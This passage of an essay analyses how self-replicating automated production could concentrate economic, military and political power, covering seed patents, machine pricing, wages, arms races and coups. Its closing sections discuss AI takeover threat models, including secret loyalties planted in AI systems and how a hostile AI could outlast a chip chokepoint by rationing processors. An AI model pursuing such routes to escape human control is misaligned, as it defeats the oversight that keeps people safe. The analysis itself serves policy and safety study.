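AI could also make skill easier to control. A British mechanic who reached Calais could work for anyone, and his old employer could not take back what he knew. A company that ran the AI in its own data centre could cut off any user, as the Autofac's operator could, unless someone stole or published the AI's files. The historical comparison is therefore least reliable about who could withhold expertise, because that depended on the individual choices of thousands of workers and could in future depend on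 a few companies.

### Seeds and the right to copy them

Soybean seed copies itself with very little skilled help. A farmer can keep part of the harvest and sow it the next year, using ordinary land and equipment. A few large companies now dominate the seed business in the United States, even though one might expect such easy copying to make it unprofitable.

Maize (corn) seed became profitable to sell because of the plant's biology. Breeders make hybrid maize by crossing two inbred parent lines, and the hybrids grow well partly because they carry two different versions of many genes. When hybrids pollinate one another, their offspring carry two different versions of only half as many genes on average, so yields usually fall and the crop becomes uneven. Farmers can still copy the seed by replanting their harvest, but they buy new seed every year because the copies are worse and the seed company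 keeps the parent lines.

By 1997 farmers planted nearly all American corn with seed from private companies, according to a history by the USDA Economic Research Service. The market was fairly concentrated even before genetically engineered crops were introduced. The four largest firms held an estimated 50 to 60% of it between 1973 and 1983, and Pioneer alone had reached 38% by the mid-1980s.

Soybeans keep their useful traits when farmers replant them, so companies relied on the law instead. Monsanto patented soybeans that survive the weedkiller glyphosate and sold them under a licence. Farella Braun + Martel's *Patent Exhaustion Does Not Apply to the Reproduction of Patented Seeds* explains that the licence barred farmers from replanting the beans they harvested or supplying them to others for planting. Farmers could sell their harvest to grain elevators, which buy and resell crops in bulk,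 and Monsanto did not restrict what the elevators did with it.

Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed the field with glyphosate and saved seed from the plants that survived. He argued that Monsanto's rights had ended with the first authorised sale, under a rule called patent exhaustion. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013). It held that the buyer of a patented article may use or resell that article but may not make new copies of it, and that Bowman had made new copies by planting and harvesting the beans.

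Bowman also argued that soybeans naturally copy themselves. The Court called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and pointed out that he had not just watched the beans multiply, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. The same reasoning would probably apply to the owner of a patented factory who ordered it to build another. But the Court left open cases in which a product copies itself outside its owner's control, or as a necessary but incidental step in some other use, according to Patent Docs' *Bowman v. Monsanto Co. (2013)*. A machine that continually replaced its own worn parts could be harder to judge than Bowman's soybeans.

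The seed business became still more concentrated in the years around the decision. The top five companies sold 59.5% of corn seed in 2000–03, while the top four sold 83.9% in 2018–20. Over the same period, the yearly value of the corn seed market rose from $2.1 billion to $7.9 billion, not adjusted for inflation or changes in planting (both sets of figures are from Seed World's *USDA Details Market Shares of Biggest Seed Industry Players*). In 2018–20, Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, and Corteva, which owns Pioneer, supplied the seed for 72% of American corn acres and 66% of soybean acres (Fuglie and MacDonald, *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power*, 2023). The same two companies own just under 80% of patents on genetically engineered crops (Investigate Midwest, *Bayer, Corteva control vast majority of GMO seed patents*, 2024).

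Patents are only part of the explanation, because mergers also reduced the number of competitors. Four firms now control most sales of seeds and farm chemicals, while six led the market in 2015 (Fuglie 2023, *Two companies accounted for more than half of corn, soybean, and cotton*). Farmers benefited in some ways. Fuglie and MacDonald find that companies spent more on research because they expected higher prices. But according to the US Department of Agriculture, as reported by Investigate Midwest, concentrated patent ownership has also reduced choice and innovation. These findings could both be true if patents encouraged research at first and later helped the successful companies keep rivals out.

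Control has held much better for seeds than it did for British textile machines, although seeds are far easier to copy. Farmers work in open fields, sell their crops publicly and have land and savings to lose in a lawsuit. They also have a reason to keep buying as long as companies bring out better varieties. Someone who copied machines in secret to make weapons would have much less to fear from a patent, and a foreign government could ignore it. Monsanto also wanted as many paying customers as it could get, so its licence could succeed without keeping soybeans away from dangerous people.

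## Who would own the capacity

Farmers can copy Monsanto's soybeans for almost nothing, but the company can still charge for them because the law forbids replanting. Without such a law, everyone who bought a self-copying machine could start selling copies, and the price should fall towards the cost of making one. This is the best economic argument that productive capacity would spread. The argument is much weaker if the machine needs something its owner cannot copy. Even cheap machines might do little for people with neither wages nor savings.

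### A machine that any buyer can copy

Suppose a machine can copy itself in a month, using $10,000 of materials, parts and energy. Each machine lasts five years and earns its owner $50,000 a year after running costs. (All figures here are invented.) At an interest rate of 10%, five years of those earnings are worth about $190,000 today, so the only firm able to make the machine could charge nearly that much for it.

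If buyers can copy the machine, the price is far lower. An owner who spends a month making a copy loses about $4,200 of ordinary earnings, so the copy costs about $14,200 in all. Owners can profit by selling copies for more than that, so competition pushes the price down to roughly that level. Slow copying would keep machines expensive. If a copy took a year, the owner would lose $50,000 of earnings and the copy would cost $60,000.

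The earnings would fall too, because more machines make more goods, which sell for less. Owners would keep adding machines until each earned only about $2,700 a year, just enough to repay its cost. By then a machine would sell for little more than $10,000, and most of the benefit would have gone to the people who buy the machines' products.

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase argued that even a firm with no competitors may struggle to keep the price of a durable good high. Once it has sold to the customers who will pay the most, it can earn more by cutting the price for everyone else. Customers expect this, so they wait. Customers for a self-copying machine have another reason to wait, because earlier buyers will soon be selling copies. A customer who expects the price to be $15,000 next month, and who would lose $4,200 by waiting, would pay at most about $19,000 today, even though the machine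 could earn ten times that.

Someone might pay to invent such a machine even without the prospect of a monopoly. Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *Perfectly competitive innovation*, argue that inventors can earn enough without one. Copies take time to make, so the earliest are scarce and sell for more than they cost to make. A buyer will also pay extra for an early machine because it can make copies to sell.

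This works better for cheap inventions than for expensive ones. If the machine in the example cost $1 billion to develop, the inventor would have to sell about 240,000 at a profit of $4,200 each to recover that cost, and every buyer would be a new competitor. An inventor without a patent might do better to sell none at first. If the inventor's firm kept every copy and had enough materials and space, one machine could become about 260,000 after eighteen months. The argument that ownership would spread therefore depends on somebody outside the firm getting a machine.

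*Corporate Cornucopia*, an essay about a company that secretly develops a nanofactory, describes how the company might delay competitors. It would at first sell only products that looked like modest advances, such as better diamonds, somewhat faster computers and cheap carbon nanotubes. By the time it revealed the nanofactory, it would have hired many of the experts who could build another, and the easiest profits would seem to be gone. Such secrecy is plausible for a desktop machine, but much less so for a network of mines, power stations and factories.

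### A part that only one firm makes

Suppose that every copy needs a chip that only one firm can make. As long as each machine earns $50,000 a year, a buyer could pay about $175,000 for the chip and still break even. The chip might be a thousandth of the machine's mass. The machine's owner would then have 99.9% closure by mass, but almost all the earnings would go to the chip's supplier.

The chip is durable too, so its maker faces the problem that Coase described. The maker could avoid this by leasing the chip for about $47,000 a year and switching it off if the customer stopped paying.

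The chip maker could earn more if machines were common than if they were rare. If 1,000 machines earn $50,000 each, it can collect about $47 million a year. If there are 10,000 machines and each earns only $10,000, it can charge about $7,300 a machine and collect $73 million. So every town could have a machine while one distant company received most of the income.

A competitor would limit this power even if its chip were worse. If a rival sold a very cheap chip that let the machine earn half as much, buyers would pay only a little over $90,000 for the better one. High prices also encourage rivals to develop such a chip, though that could take years.

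### Other things that stay scarce

Chips are an example of what economists call a complement, something that becomes more useful when another good is plentiful. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the owners of complements have usually gained more from new technologies than the people who developed them. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded the goods that trains carried, rather than to railway owners.

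AI models and designs complement factories and cost almost nothing to copy, so they stay scarce only if their owners keep them secret or enforce legal rights. A company that runs its model in its own data centre can charge each factory for using it. If someone published a model that was nearly as good, the company could charge little more than the cost of computing plus the value of its model's advantage.

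Land, ore and energy are scarce for physical reasons. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reports that less than 5% of income now goes to natural resources. If that share held steady, landowners and mine owners would grow richer only as fast as the economy as a whole. If growth came to depend on resources that nothing could replace, their owners' share would rise towards 100%. That seems a long way off for land, since by Trammell and Patel's figures the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

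Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, asked whether cheap, general-purpose production by desktop nanofactories in every home would cause deflation, a lasting general fall in prices. He concluded that central banks could counter it with inflation. This is a reasonable answer about average prices, but it doesn't address who would gain. If manufactured goods became 99% cheaper and the central bank kept average prices steady, other prices, such as rents, would have to rise, and a tenant who owned a nanofactory could still be worse off than the landlord.

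In his nanotechnology scenarios, the economist Robin Hanson distinguished several changes that people often treat as one. General-purpose factories might replace specialised ones, production might move closer to customers, capacity might become so cheap that much of it stood idle, or machines might copy themselves. These changes may affect ownership differently. A town with its own general-purpose factory could still depend on an outside company for every design, whether or not the factory could copy itself.

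### Local knowledge and large firms

Small owners know their own business, which is an advantage that is hard to buy. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never run an economy efficiently because so much useful knowledge is local, and people often cannot put it into words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this case for leaving control with the people who have local knowledge.

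Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. A manager who owns her café can carry on without headquarters if they fall out, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If only she can have that knowledge, the model favours letting her own the café. If software can record it and send it to headquarters, central ownership is certain to produce more value when

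λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times as valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés, and α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that a manager could still get on her own. If α is 0.5, coordination has to make extra effort more than 2.5 times as valuable.

Headquarters also has limited attention. The model allows for this by supposing that it can follow only *K* of its *N* sites, which changes the condition to

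λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 sites and α at 0.5, a headquarters that can follow only ten of them needs λ above 15. If AI lets it follow all 100, it needs only about 1.5. In an automated economy, a company that owned hundreds of factories might no longer need a local partner who knew how to keep an old furnace running.

Retailing gives some evidence that computers can centralise decisions. In the 1980s the headquarters of the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. But computers were not the only reason large chains grew, and these figures are mostly about ordinary software.

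AI could also help small firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local owners may be able to do without a headquarters if its knowledge becomes easy to transfer. A small workshop with a good AI model might match a large company's engineers and buyers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control to prevail where sites depend heavily on one another, such as factories that make each other's parts. However, independent firms already coordinate such work through contracts, and AI could make those contracts cheaper to write and check.

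A large firm can have millions of shareholders. Whether households share in its income depends on what they own and whether anyone still pays them to work.

### What would happen to wages

At present, machines and workers mostly make each other more useful. When a firm buys more machines without hiring more people to run them, each extra machine adds less and the workers become more valuable. This has helped keep labour's share of income (about two-thirds in Trammell and Korinek's example) fairly stable for a long time.

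Their simplest model of full automation is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *Y* is output, *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are how much each produces. Machines can now do everything workers do, so output can grow even if the number of workers stays the same. Labour's share is *BL* divided by *Y*.

Suppose workers at first produce 70 units out of 100, machines produce the other 30, and machine output doubles every year. Labour's share falls to about 7% after five years and 0.2% after ten, but each worker still earns as much as before. A tiny labour share of income does not necessarily mean poverty, because total income is much larger.

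Wages could rise or fall. If people remained even slightly different from machines in what they did best, plentiful machines would make their work more valuable, and Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise quickly. But if people and robots were interchangeable and both needed scarce land, wages could fall towards zero as robots improved. Wages could also fall if investors switched from buying tools for workers to buying robots, much as a farm worker would earn less if the owner sold the tractor to pay for a machine that needed no driver.

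Self-copying machines alone would not cause all this. If robots could build more robots and factories, but people still had to provide care, teaching and other services, labour would probably keep a substantial share of income. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which labour's share stays constant while the stock of machines and the output of consumer goods both grow rapidly. They set it aside because it depends on a precise assumption about how those goods are made. A less exact version seems quite possible for a time, because robots that can weld may still be bad at looking after children.

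There is little sign of the change so far. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek say that any rise in capital's share has been modest and that other causes could easily explain it. In work then unpublished, one of them had also studied the supply chains for robots and computers and found little evidence that machines were starting to drive their own growth.

### Starting wealth and the dispute over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

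If most income came from capital, people's incomes would depend on what they owned at the start. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated because rich people save more and get higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because more capital usually raised wages and lowered returns, which limited concentration. They think he will be right once machines can replace labour, because more capital will no longer have those effects.

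Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 10% of American households own 93% of the shares that households hold in listed companies, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Much of what poorer households do own is housing, which is of little use for making robots.

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution, it is 0.42. The highest recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return.

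Differences in saving would then widen the gap, and fast growth would make them matter much more. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and live entirely on their investments. One reinvests 90% of the income and the other reinvests half. If capital earns 5% a year, the bigger saver is about 21% richer after ten years. If it earns 50%, the bigger saver is more than four times as rich after ten years and nearly twenty times as rich after twenty.

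Rich investors may also get better returns because they can buy into private companies that are closed to the public. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could narrow this advantage by pooling small savings or making private companies easier to value.

They expect much the same between countries. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing machines for underused workers, but that would no longer help if machines did not need workers. Mineral wealth would be a limited substitute because natural resources account for a small share of world income and can also be foreign-owned. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

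Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share would fall to zero. For that to happen, unless machines can replace people perfectly, capital would have to keep growing without limit, so it would always have to earn enough to cover depreciation and persuade people to save. Rapid progress makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, the machines have to earn more than 33% a year, however many there are. Otherwise, investment slows and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80%.

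A doubling time of 1.2 years means growth of about 78% a year, after replacing worn-out equipment. Albrecht is probably right that no return of this size can last forever, but if Binder's estimates are roughly right, an automated economy could stay above the threshold for many years. Even if capital's share stopped at 80%, labour would have lost more than half its present share.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *Dos Capital*. He doubts that people would keep owning the capital if AI systems were better than humans at every kind of work, including investment. AI systems would soon own most property if the law let them, and they might not respect the law if it didn't. So Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on people keeping control of AI and on courts continuing to protect property through enormous changes. Trammell and Patel accept that democracy might not survive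 by default, but think it could with careful planning.

Mowshowitz also disagrees about what matters, which for him is poverty and power. He would happily live in great comfort while somebody else owned a galaxy, provided that the rich could not turn their wealth into power over him. He thinks a small tax on such a rich economy could deal with poverty. That seems right, as long as somebody is still able to collect the tax.

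### Remedies

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They admit that it would slow growth and be hard to enforce. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor reinvests all returns in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much in the second country as in the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this will take less than a year.

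Albrecht points out that people would save less even under a worldwide tax, so workers would have fewer machines to work with and wages would be lower. This objection is serious as long as most people live on wages. It is much weaker once wages are a tiny part of income, because the government could then give people more from the tax than they lost in pay.

Other taxes have different drawbacks:

- A flat tax on consumption, paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. It would narrow the gap in living standards, but Trammell and Patel think the ownership of capital would still become more and more concentrated.
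- A tax on large inheritances would probably discourage saving less than a yearly tax on capital, since much of what people leave is money they had expected to spend themselves. Mowshowitz objects that there might be few inheritances to tax if medicine put an end to ageing.
- A tax on land and minerals would not drive them abroad. It could raise at most about 5% of income, which Trammell and Patel consider too little to limit inequality. But in an economy twenty times as large, 5% is as much as everyone earns today, so it could do a great deal for the poor.

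Governments could instead give everyone a share in the capital. A public fund might own part of every large company and pay a yearly dividend, or each person might receive shares directly. Trammell and Patel note that the state could own all the capital while AI-run firms competed. But whoever controlled the state would also control production. Giving people their own shares would avoid that, though some would sell them and have nothing left to live on. Restrictions on selling would help but would give people less control over what they owned.

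Making designs free to copy would need no tax. Free designs worked fairly well for RepRap, but mainly because the motors and chips were already cheap. In the earlier example, suppose a designer charged $50,000 for permission to make each copy. The chip maker could then charge at most $125,000. If the design became free, the chip maker could raise its price to $175,000, and buyers would be no better off. So open designs help most when competing suppliers sell the parts. They also make it easier for dangerous people to build the machine.

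### When capacity would spread or concentrate

Machines would spread widely if people outside the original firm could get one, if they were free to copy it or nobody could stop them, and if several suppliers competed to provide the parts and AI it needed. All three conditions have to hold. A single patented part, or an AI model that only one company runs, could direct most of the income to one owner even if the machines were everywhere.

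Widespread ownership of self-replicating machines would not guarantee everyone an income. If copying is unrestricted, a machine earns little more than it costs, so a household that owned one would gain mainly from cheaper goods. People would still need wages, savings, land or government payments to buy those goods.

Concentration might not last, since high profits attract competitors, but fast growth would make even a temporary monopoly important. If rivals needed five years to make a substitute for the chip, a firm whose factories doubled every year would be 32 times as large by then.

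## Military and political power when production needs few people

A company or country whose factories double every year would gain a lot from a few years without competitors. No country has had a fully automated economy, so forecasts of how one would behave are scenarios worked out from chosen assumptions. A careful scenario can show that an outcome is possible and what it depends on, but it is poor evidence of how likely that outcome is.

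### How a head start compounds

Binder thinks a head start in automated production would matter enormously in war, because military power still rests on industrial capacity. An automated arms industry would need no workers, and the armies it supplied would need fewer and fewer soldiers. A country with a small population could then outgun a much more populous one.

The advantage depends heavily on the doubling time. The table assumes that two countries start at the same size and grow equally fast once they begin.

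| Doubling time | Leader's output after a one-month head start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 0.3% larger | 6% larger | 13% larger |
| 2 years | 3% larger | 2 times as large | 4 times as large |
| 1 year | 6% larger | 4 times as large | 16 times as large |
| 8 months | 9% larger | 8 times as large | 64 times as large |
| 4 months | 19% larger | 64 times as large | 4,096 times as large |

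Countries that start at the same time with equal output can also become unequal if they reinvest different shares of it. Suppose an economy that reinvests everything grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, which is close to Binder's estimates, and a rival that reinvests half grows at 0.4. After two years, the first country has 2.2 times the output of the second.

But if the second country spent the other half on weapons, it would have the stronger army at that point, since the first would have bought none. The first would need about five months of making only weapons to catch up. So the country that grows fastest is vulnerable for a while, and its rival knows that its own position will worsen if it waits.

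### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

A lead widens only if the leader grows faster, so Davidson's argument needs growth to speed up as an economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the formula

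*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. A country twice as large then grows twice as fast. Suppose the larger of two countries starts with twice the output of the smaller and grows at 10% a year, while the smaller grows at 5%. The larger has three times the output after five years, 11 times after nine, and about 100 times a few weeks before the end of the tenth year. At ten years the formula gives it infinite output, so real growth would have to slow down before then, but by that time the gap could already be decisive.

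Countries that trade freely with each other grow more like one large economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc of all other countries. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already have that much.

He also thinks the United States might reach it alone, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would give the United States about 70%. This comparison is weak because Britain started from a tiny share and never came close to half. Its rise also took generations, and other countries copied its machines during that time.

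No country makes everything it needs, either. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere by a factor of three. An economy that doubles every year would recover from that loss in about 19 months, so a determined government might accept it, or cut its trade gradually instead. But this calculation assumes that a country would have less of everything, when it could lose some goods entirely. If the United States lost access to ASML's lithography machines or to Chinese robot joints, it would have to learn to make them before it could grow at its previous rate again, and nobody knows how long that would take.

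Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Copying is easier than inventing, and rivals can take apart any robot they can buy. Even a company's announcements can help them. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing.

The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by directing workers in a German factory to build robots, but those robots, and the robots they built in turn, would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German owners might keep most of the profit. A government could forbid its companies to sell this service abroad, but they would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese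 competitors.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the secrets and foreign spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about spies is a good one, since people like Samuel Slater carried most of Britain's textile secrets abroad. But buyers could still copy the machines that the leader sells, and a country that sold nothing would give up much of the income that made its lead worth having.

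Davidson thinks one country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the others from copying it. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The members might hesitate, because if 51 countries could leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome that fear.

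A temporary lead could also become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output for a few years might claim 90% of the solar system's resources, and it would keep them after everyone else had caught up with its technology.

A single company would find all this much harder. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, the company would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling unlikely, but later added that it seemed more plausible if the company's AI had already improved far beyond human level.

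### Small states

Small countries could gain too, since their populations would no longer limit what they could make. The researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of the United Arab Emirates in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. If the United States restricted the building of robot factories and the Emirates allowed it, the Emirates might raise their income a hundredfold. Shulman thinks they would allow the factories, and that their success would persuade stricter countries to follow.

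Land would eventually limit such a country. The Emirates have an area of roughly 80,000 square kilometres. Solar panels covering all of it and averaging 40 watts per square metre would generate about 3.2 terawatts, enough for Feynman's billion Autofacs. That would make the Emirates a major industrial power, but a country the size of Australia could generate almost a hundred times as much.

Larger countries could also stop the Emirates much sooner by refusing to sell them chips or by bombing the power lines. A small state would therefore need either a powerful ally or enough time to build defences before anyone took it seriously as a threat.

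### Arms races and striking first

Gubrud (1997) argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that armed rivals with self-replicating production could not coexist peacefully for long. During the Cold War, once each superpower could destroy the other, another thousand missiles changed little. With self-replicating factories, a country that falls one round of copying behind its rival has about half as many weapons. Gubrud was writing about molecular machines, which might copy themselves in 15 minutes. At that rate, a government that hesitated for an hour would face an enemy with 16 times its production.

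He thought a crisis would be just as dangerous once both sides had armed. Their forces would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, in enormous numbers and at very short range. Whichever side attacked first, everywhere at once, could destroy much of the other's force before it could respond, and both sides would know this.

The argument is much weaker when the machines are ordinary factories. If they double once a year, a month's delay means having 6% less production capacity, and new power stations and steel mills are easy to see from a satellite. Governments would have time to notice a build-up and respond. Gubrud accepted that ordinary machinery would copy itself much more slowly, although he thought any fully automated production system was potentially self-replicating.

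A sudden switch from civilian goods to weapons would be harder to deal with. If a country's automated economy were ten times the size of its present one, spending half its output on weapons for a month would equal 14 years of military spending at 3% of present output a year. American factories took years to convert fully in the 1940s, partly because firms had to find and train workers. A software update could prepare robots for a new job, though the factories would still need new tools and materials. Two countries with small armies and huge civilian industries could therefore have great fear of each other.

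Nuclear weapons complicate forecasts that one country could conquer another by outproducing it. A country with four times as many factories as its rival would still lose its cities if the rival's missiles got through. Gubrud imagined ways to prevent this, such as huge numbers of interceptors, deep shelters for the whole population and insect-sized devices that disable missiles before launch, but he doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to rely on them. A country that was falling behind could also build more warheads. The world had made about 125,000 by the time he wrote, and he thought a state with American resources could make hundreds of thousands with existing technology.

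Gubrud's forecast has not come true so far. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Kosal wrote that the idea of nanotechnology weapons that change the balance of power "remains to be realized". This does not refute Gubrud's reasoning, since nobody has built the replicating machines it assumes, but it suggests that his timing was wrong. He expected governments to face these questions within the first few decades of this century.

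High closure might also make war more likely. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, argues that countries that can make everything for themselves have less reason to stay on good terms with others. Gubrud feared the same, and expected rivals to quarrel over the seabed and space as trade declined. When a country imports parts, a rival can also put pressure on it without violence, though a country that depended on one foreign chip plant might be tempted to seize it.

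Shulman is more hopeful about agreements because he thinks each bloc would dislike being militarily helpless more than it would enjoy having its rivals at its mercy. If so, each should prefer a deal that rules out both outcomes to a race it could win or lose. The blocs would need to agree on inspections before anyone was clearly ahead, because a clear leader would have less to gain from a deal and its rivals would have less reason to trust it.

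He also explains why one country's caution would achieve little by itself. A country that refused to automate its industry while its rivals went ahead might be left defenceless, whereas Germany could close its nuclear power stations without that risk.

### Rulers who need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Automated production could also change how governments treat their own people. Binder argues that states have answered to their citizens partly because they needed their taxes and military service. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, he says, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate." He offers no evidence for the comparison, but political scientists have studied it for decades.

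Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and religion. One of his explanations was that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people make fewer demands. Another was that oil pays for police and soldiers.

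Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil countries might be undemocratic for reasons that predate their oil, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over revenue that foreign companies had kept.

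The disagreement makes Binder's claim much less certain than it sounds. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. A government would resemble a modern oil state more if it owned the robot factories than if it had to tax millions of shareholders. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so established institutions may survive when a government gains a new source of income.

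But oil states are only a partial test, because even the richest oil monarch needs officers to keep order, and they could change sides. Workers can also force a government to negotiate. In August 1980, striking shipyard workers in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. Sixteen months later the government sent in the army against the union, and it succeeded because enough soldiers obeyed. In a fully automated country, a strike would stop nothing important and there would be no soldiers to refuse orders. Every existing state has depended on workers, soldiers or both, so research on oil states may understate the danger.

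People could lose political power without anyone planning it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without people. If companies and governments replace people with AI one job at a time, people may lose their influence over all three even if each replacement looks sensible. The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer employed many people could lobby for laws that suited them, and governments that depended on those companies' taxes would have good reason to listen.

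This seems plausible for an economy close to full automation, but people would still have influence through votes, courts and property for some time. They could use it to secure a share of the factories or a guaranteed income while governments still needed them. That favours acting early, because voters are in a much stronger position while the country depends on their work than when they can appeal only to a constitution.

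### Coups without soldiers

A small group might also take power suddenly. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says democracies avoid coups largely because the losing side expects to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. The losers expect decent treatment and another chance at the next election. A would-be dictator also needs many people to cooperate, and AI could replace those who refuse.

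*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could have AI systems built to be loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give the systems a secret loyalty that would remain after the army bought them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning and hacking.

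Automated production would make any of these more dangerous. A group that controlled robot factories could build its own army instead of winning over the existing one. It would still have to hide the buildup from the government, which would be hard if the factories took a year to double and much easier if they took a few weeks.

Shulman's main remedy is to design military AI to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Several political parties should be able to inspect the systems, and changing their rules should take a large majority. An army built this way would not obey someone merely because they held the password. But in a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament often each claim that the other is breaking the law, so the AI might have to decide which is right. The better the AI can resist changes to its instructions, the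 more important it is that its designers got them right.

Elections may also come too rarely. With a doubling time of four months, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold during a four-year term. Shulman compares this to a British prime minister elected in 1800 who is still in office today because the next election has not yet been held. He suggests more frequent elections, though in the United States this would probably require a constitutional amendment.

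### AI systems that no longer need people

An AI system that turned against people today would still need them to run its power stations, repair its data centres and make its chips. If they refused, it would eventually stop working. That protection weakens as machines become able to run and repair their own supply chain, and it would disappear with full closure.

The protection could fail well before then, because an AI system would need fewer new chips to survive than to grow. Suppose, using invented figures, that processors last five years in use and the system could manage with a tenth of those it controlled. If the rest did not degrade in storage, it could use its processors in ten successive batches and last 50 years without new chips. It would still need electricity, cooling and robots for repairs, but machines could make most of the equipment for these long before they could make lithography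 machines. So a chip chokepoint that limits growth effectively might still do little to stop a system that only had to survive until it learned to make chips.

An AI system that still relied on human workers might not need their consent to its aims. Many of them might not know what their work was for, or might do it because they needed the pay. The system could then build a good deal before it had robots of its own, although a large project that relied on thousands of workers would be hard to keep secret.

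Davidson and Hadshar argue that a faster industrial explosion would let AI systems overthrow people sooner, other things being equal. It would also increase the supply of computer chips and electricity, helping the systems become more capable. A robot sector that makes 1% of a country's output has to double nearly seven times to match the rest of the economy. People would have more than six years to find out whether they could trust the AI running it if the sector doubled every year, and just over two if it doubled every four months. These limits are generous, because a hostile system would need only enough of the economy to maintain and defend itself, rather than half of it.

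Time matters because people would use it to test and correct the systems. Shulman thinks that once AI was powerful enough to hack the servers it runs on, having two years rather than two months for that work could make an enormous difference to researchers. He says in the first interview that even someone who wanted very fast growth might settle for an economy that doubled every year instead of every month.

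But a country that slowed down on its own would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Governments could partly check this by tracking where the world's AI chips are, but Shulman points out that they would have to set up the system years in advance. If they waited until factories were doubling every few months, the balance of power could change several times before they finished negotiating.

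## Keeping widely held production equipment safe

Suppose that each owner of a self-replicating production system has a 1% chance of using it dangerously in a given year. With ten owners, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With 100 owners it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. If *p* is each owner's chance and *n* is the number of owners, the formula is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

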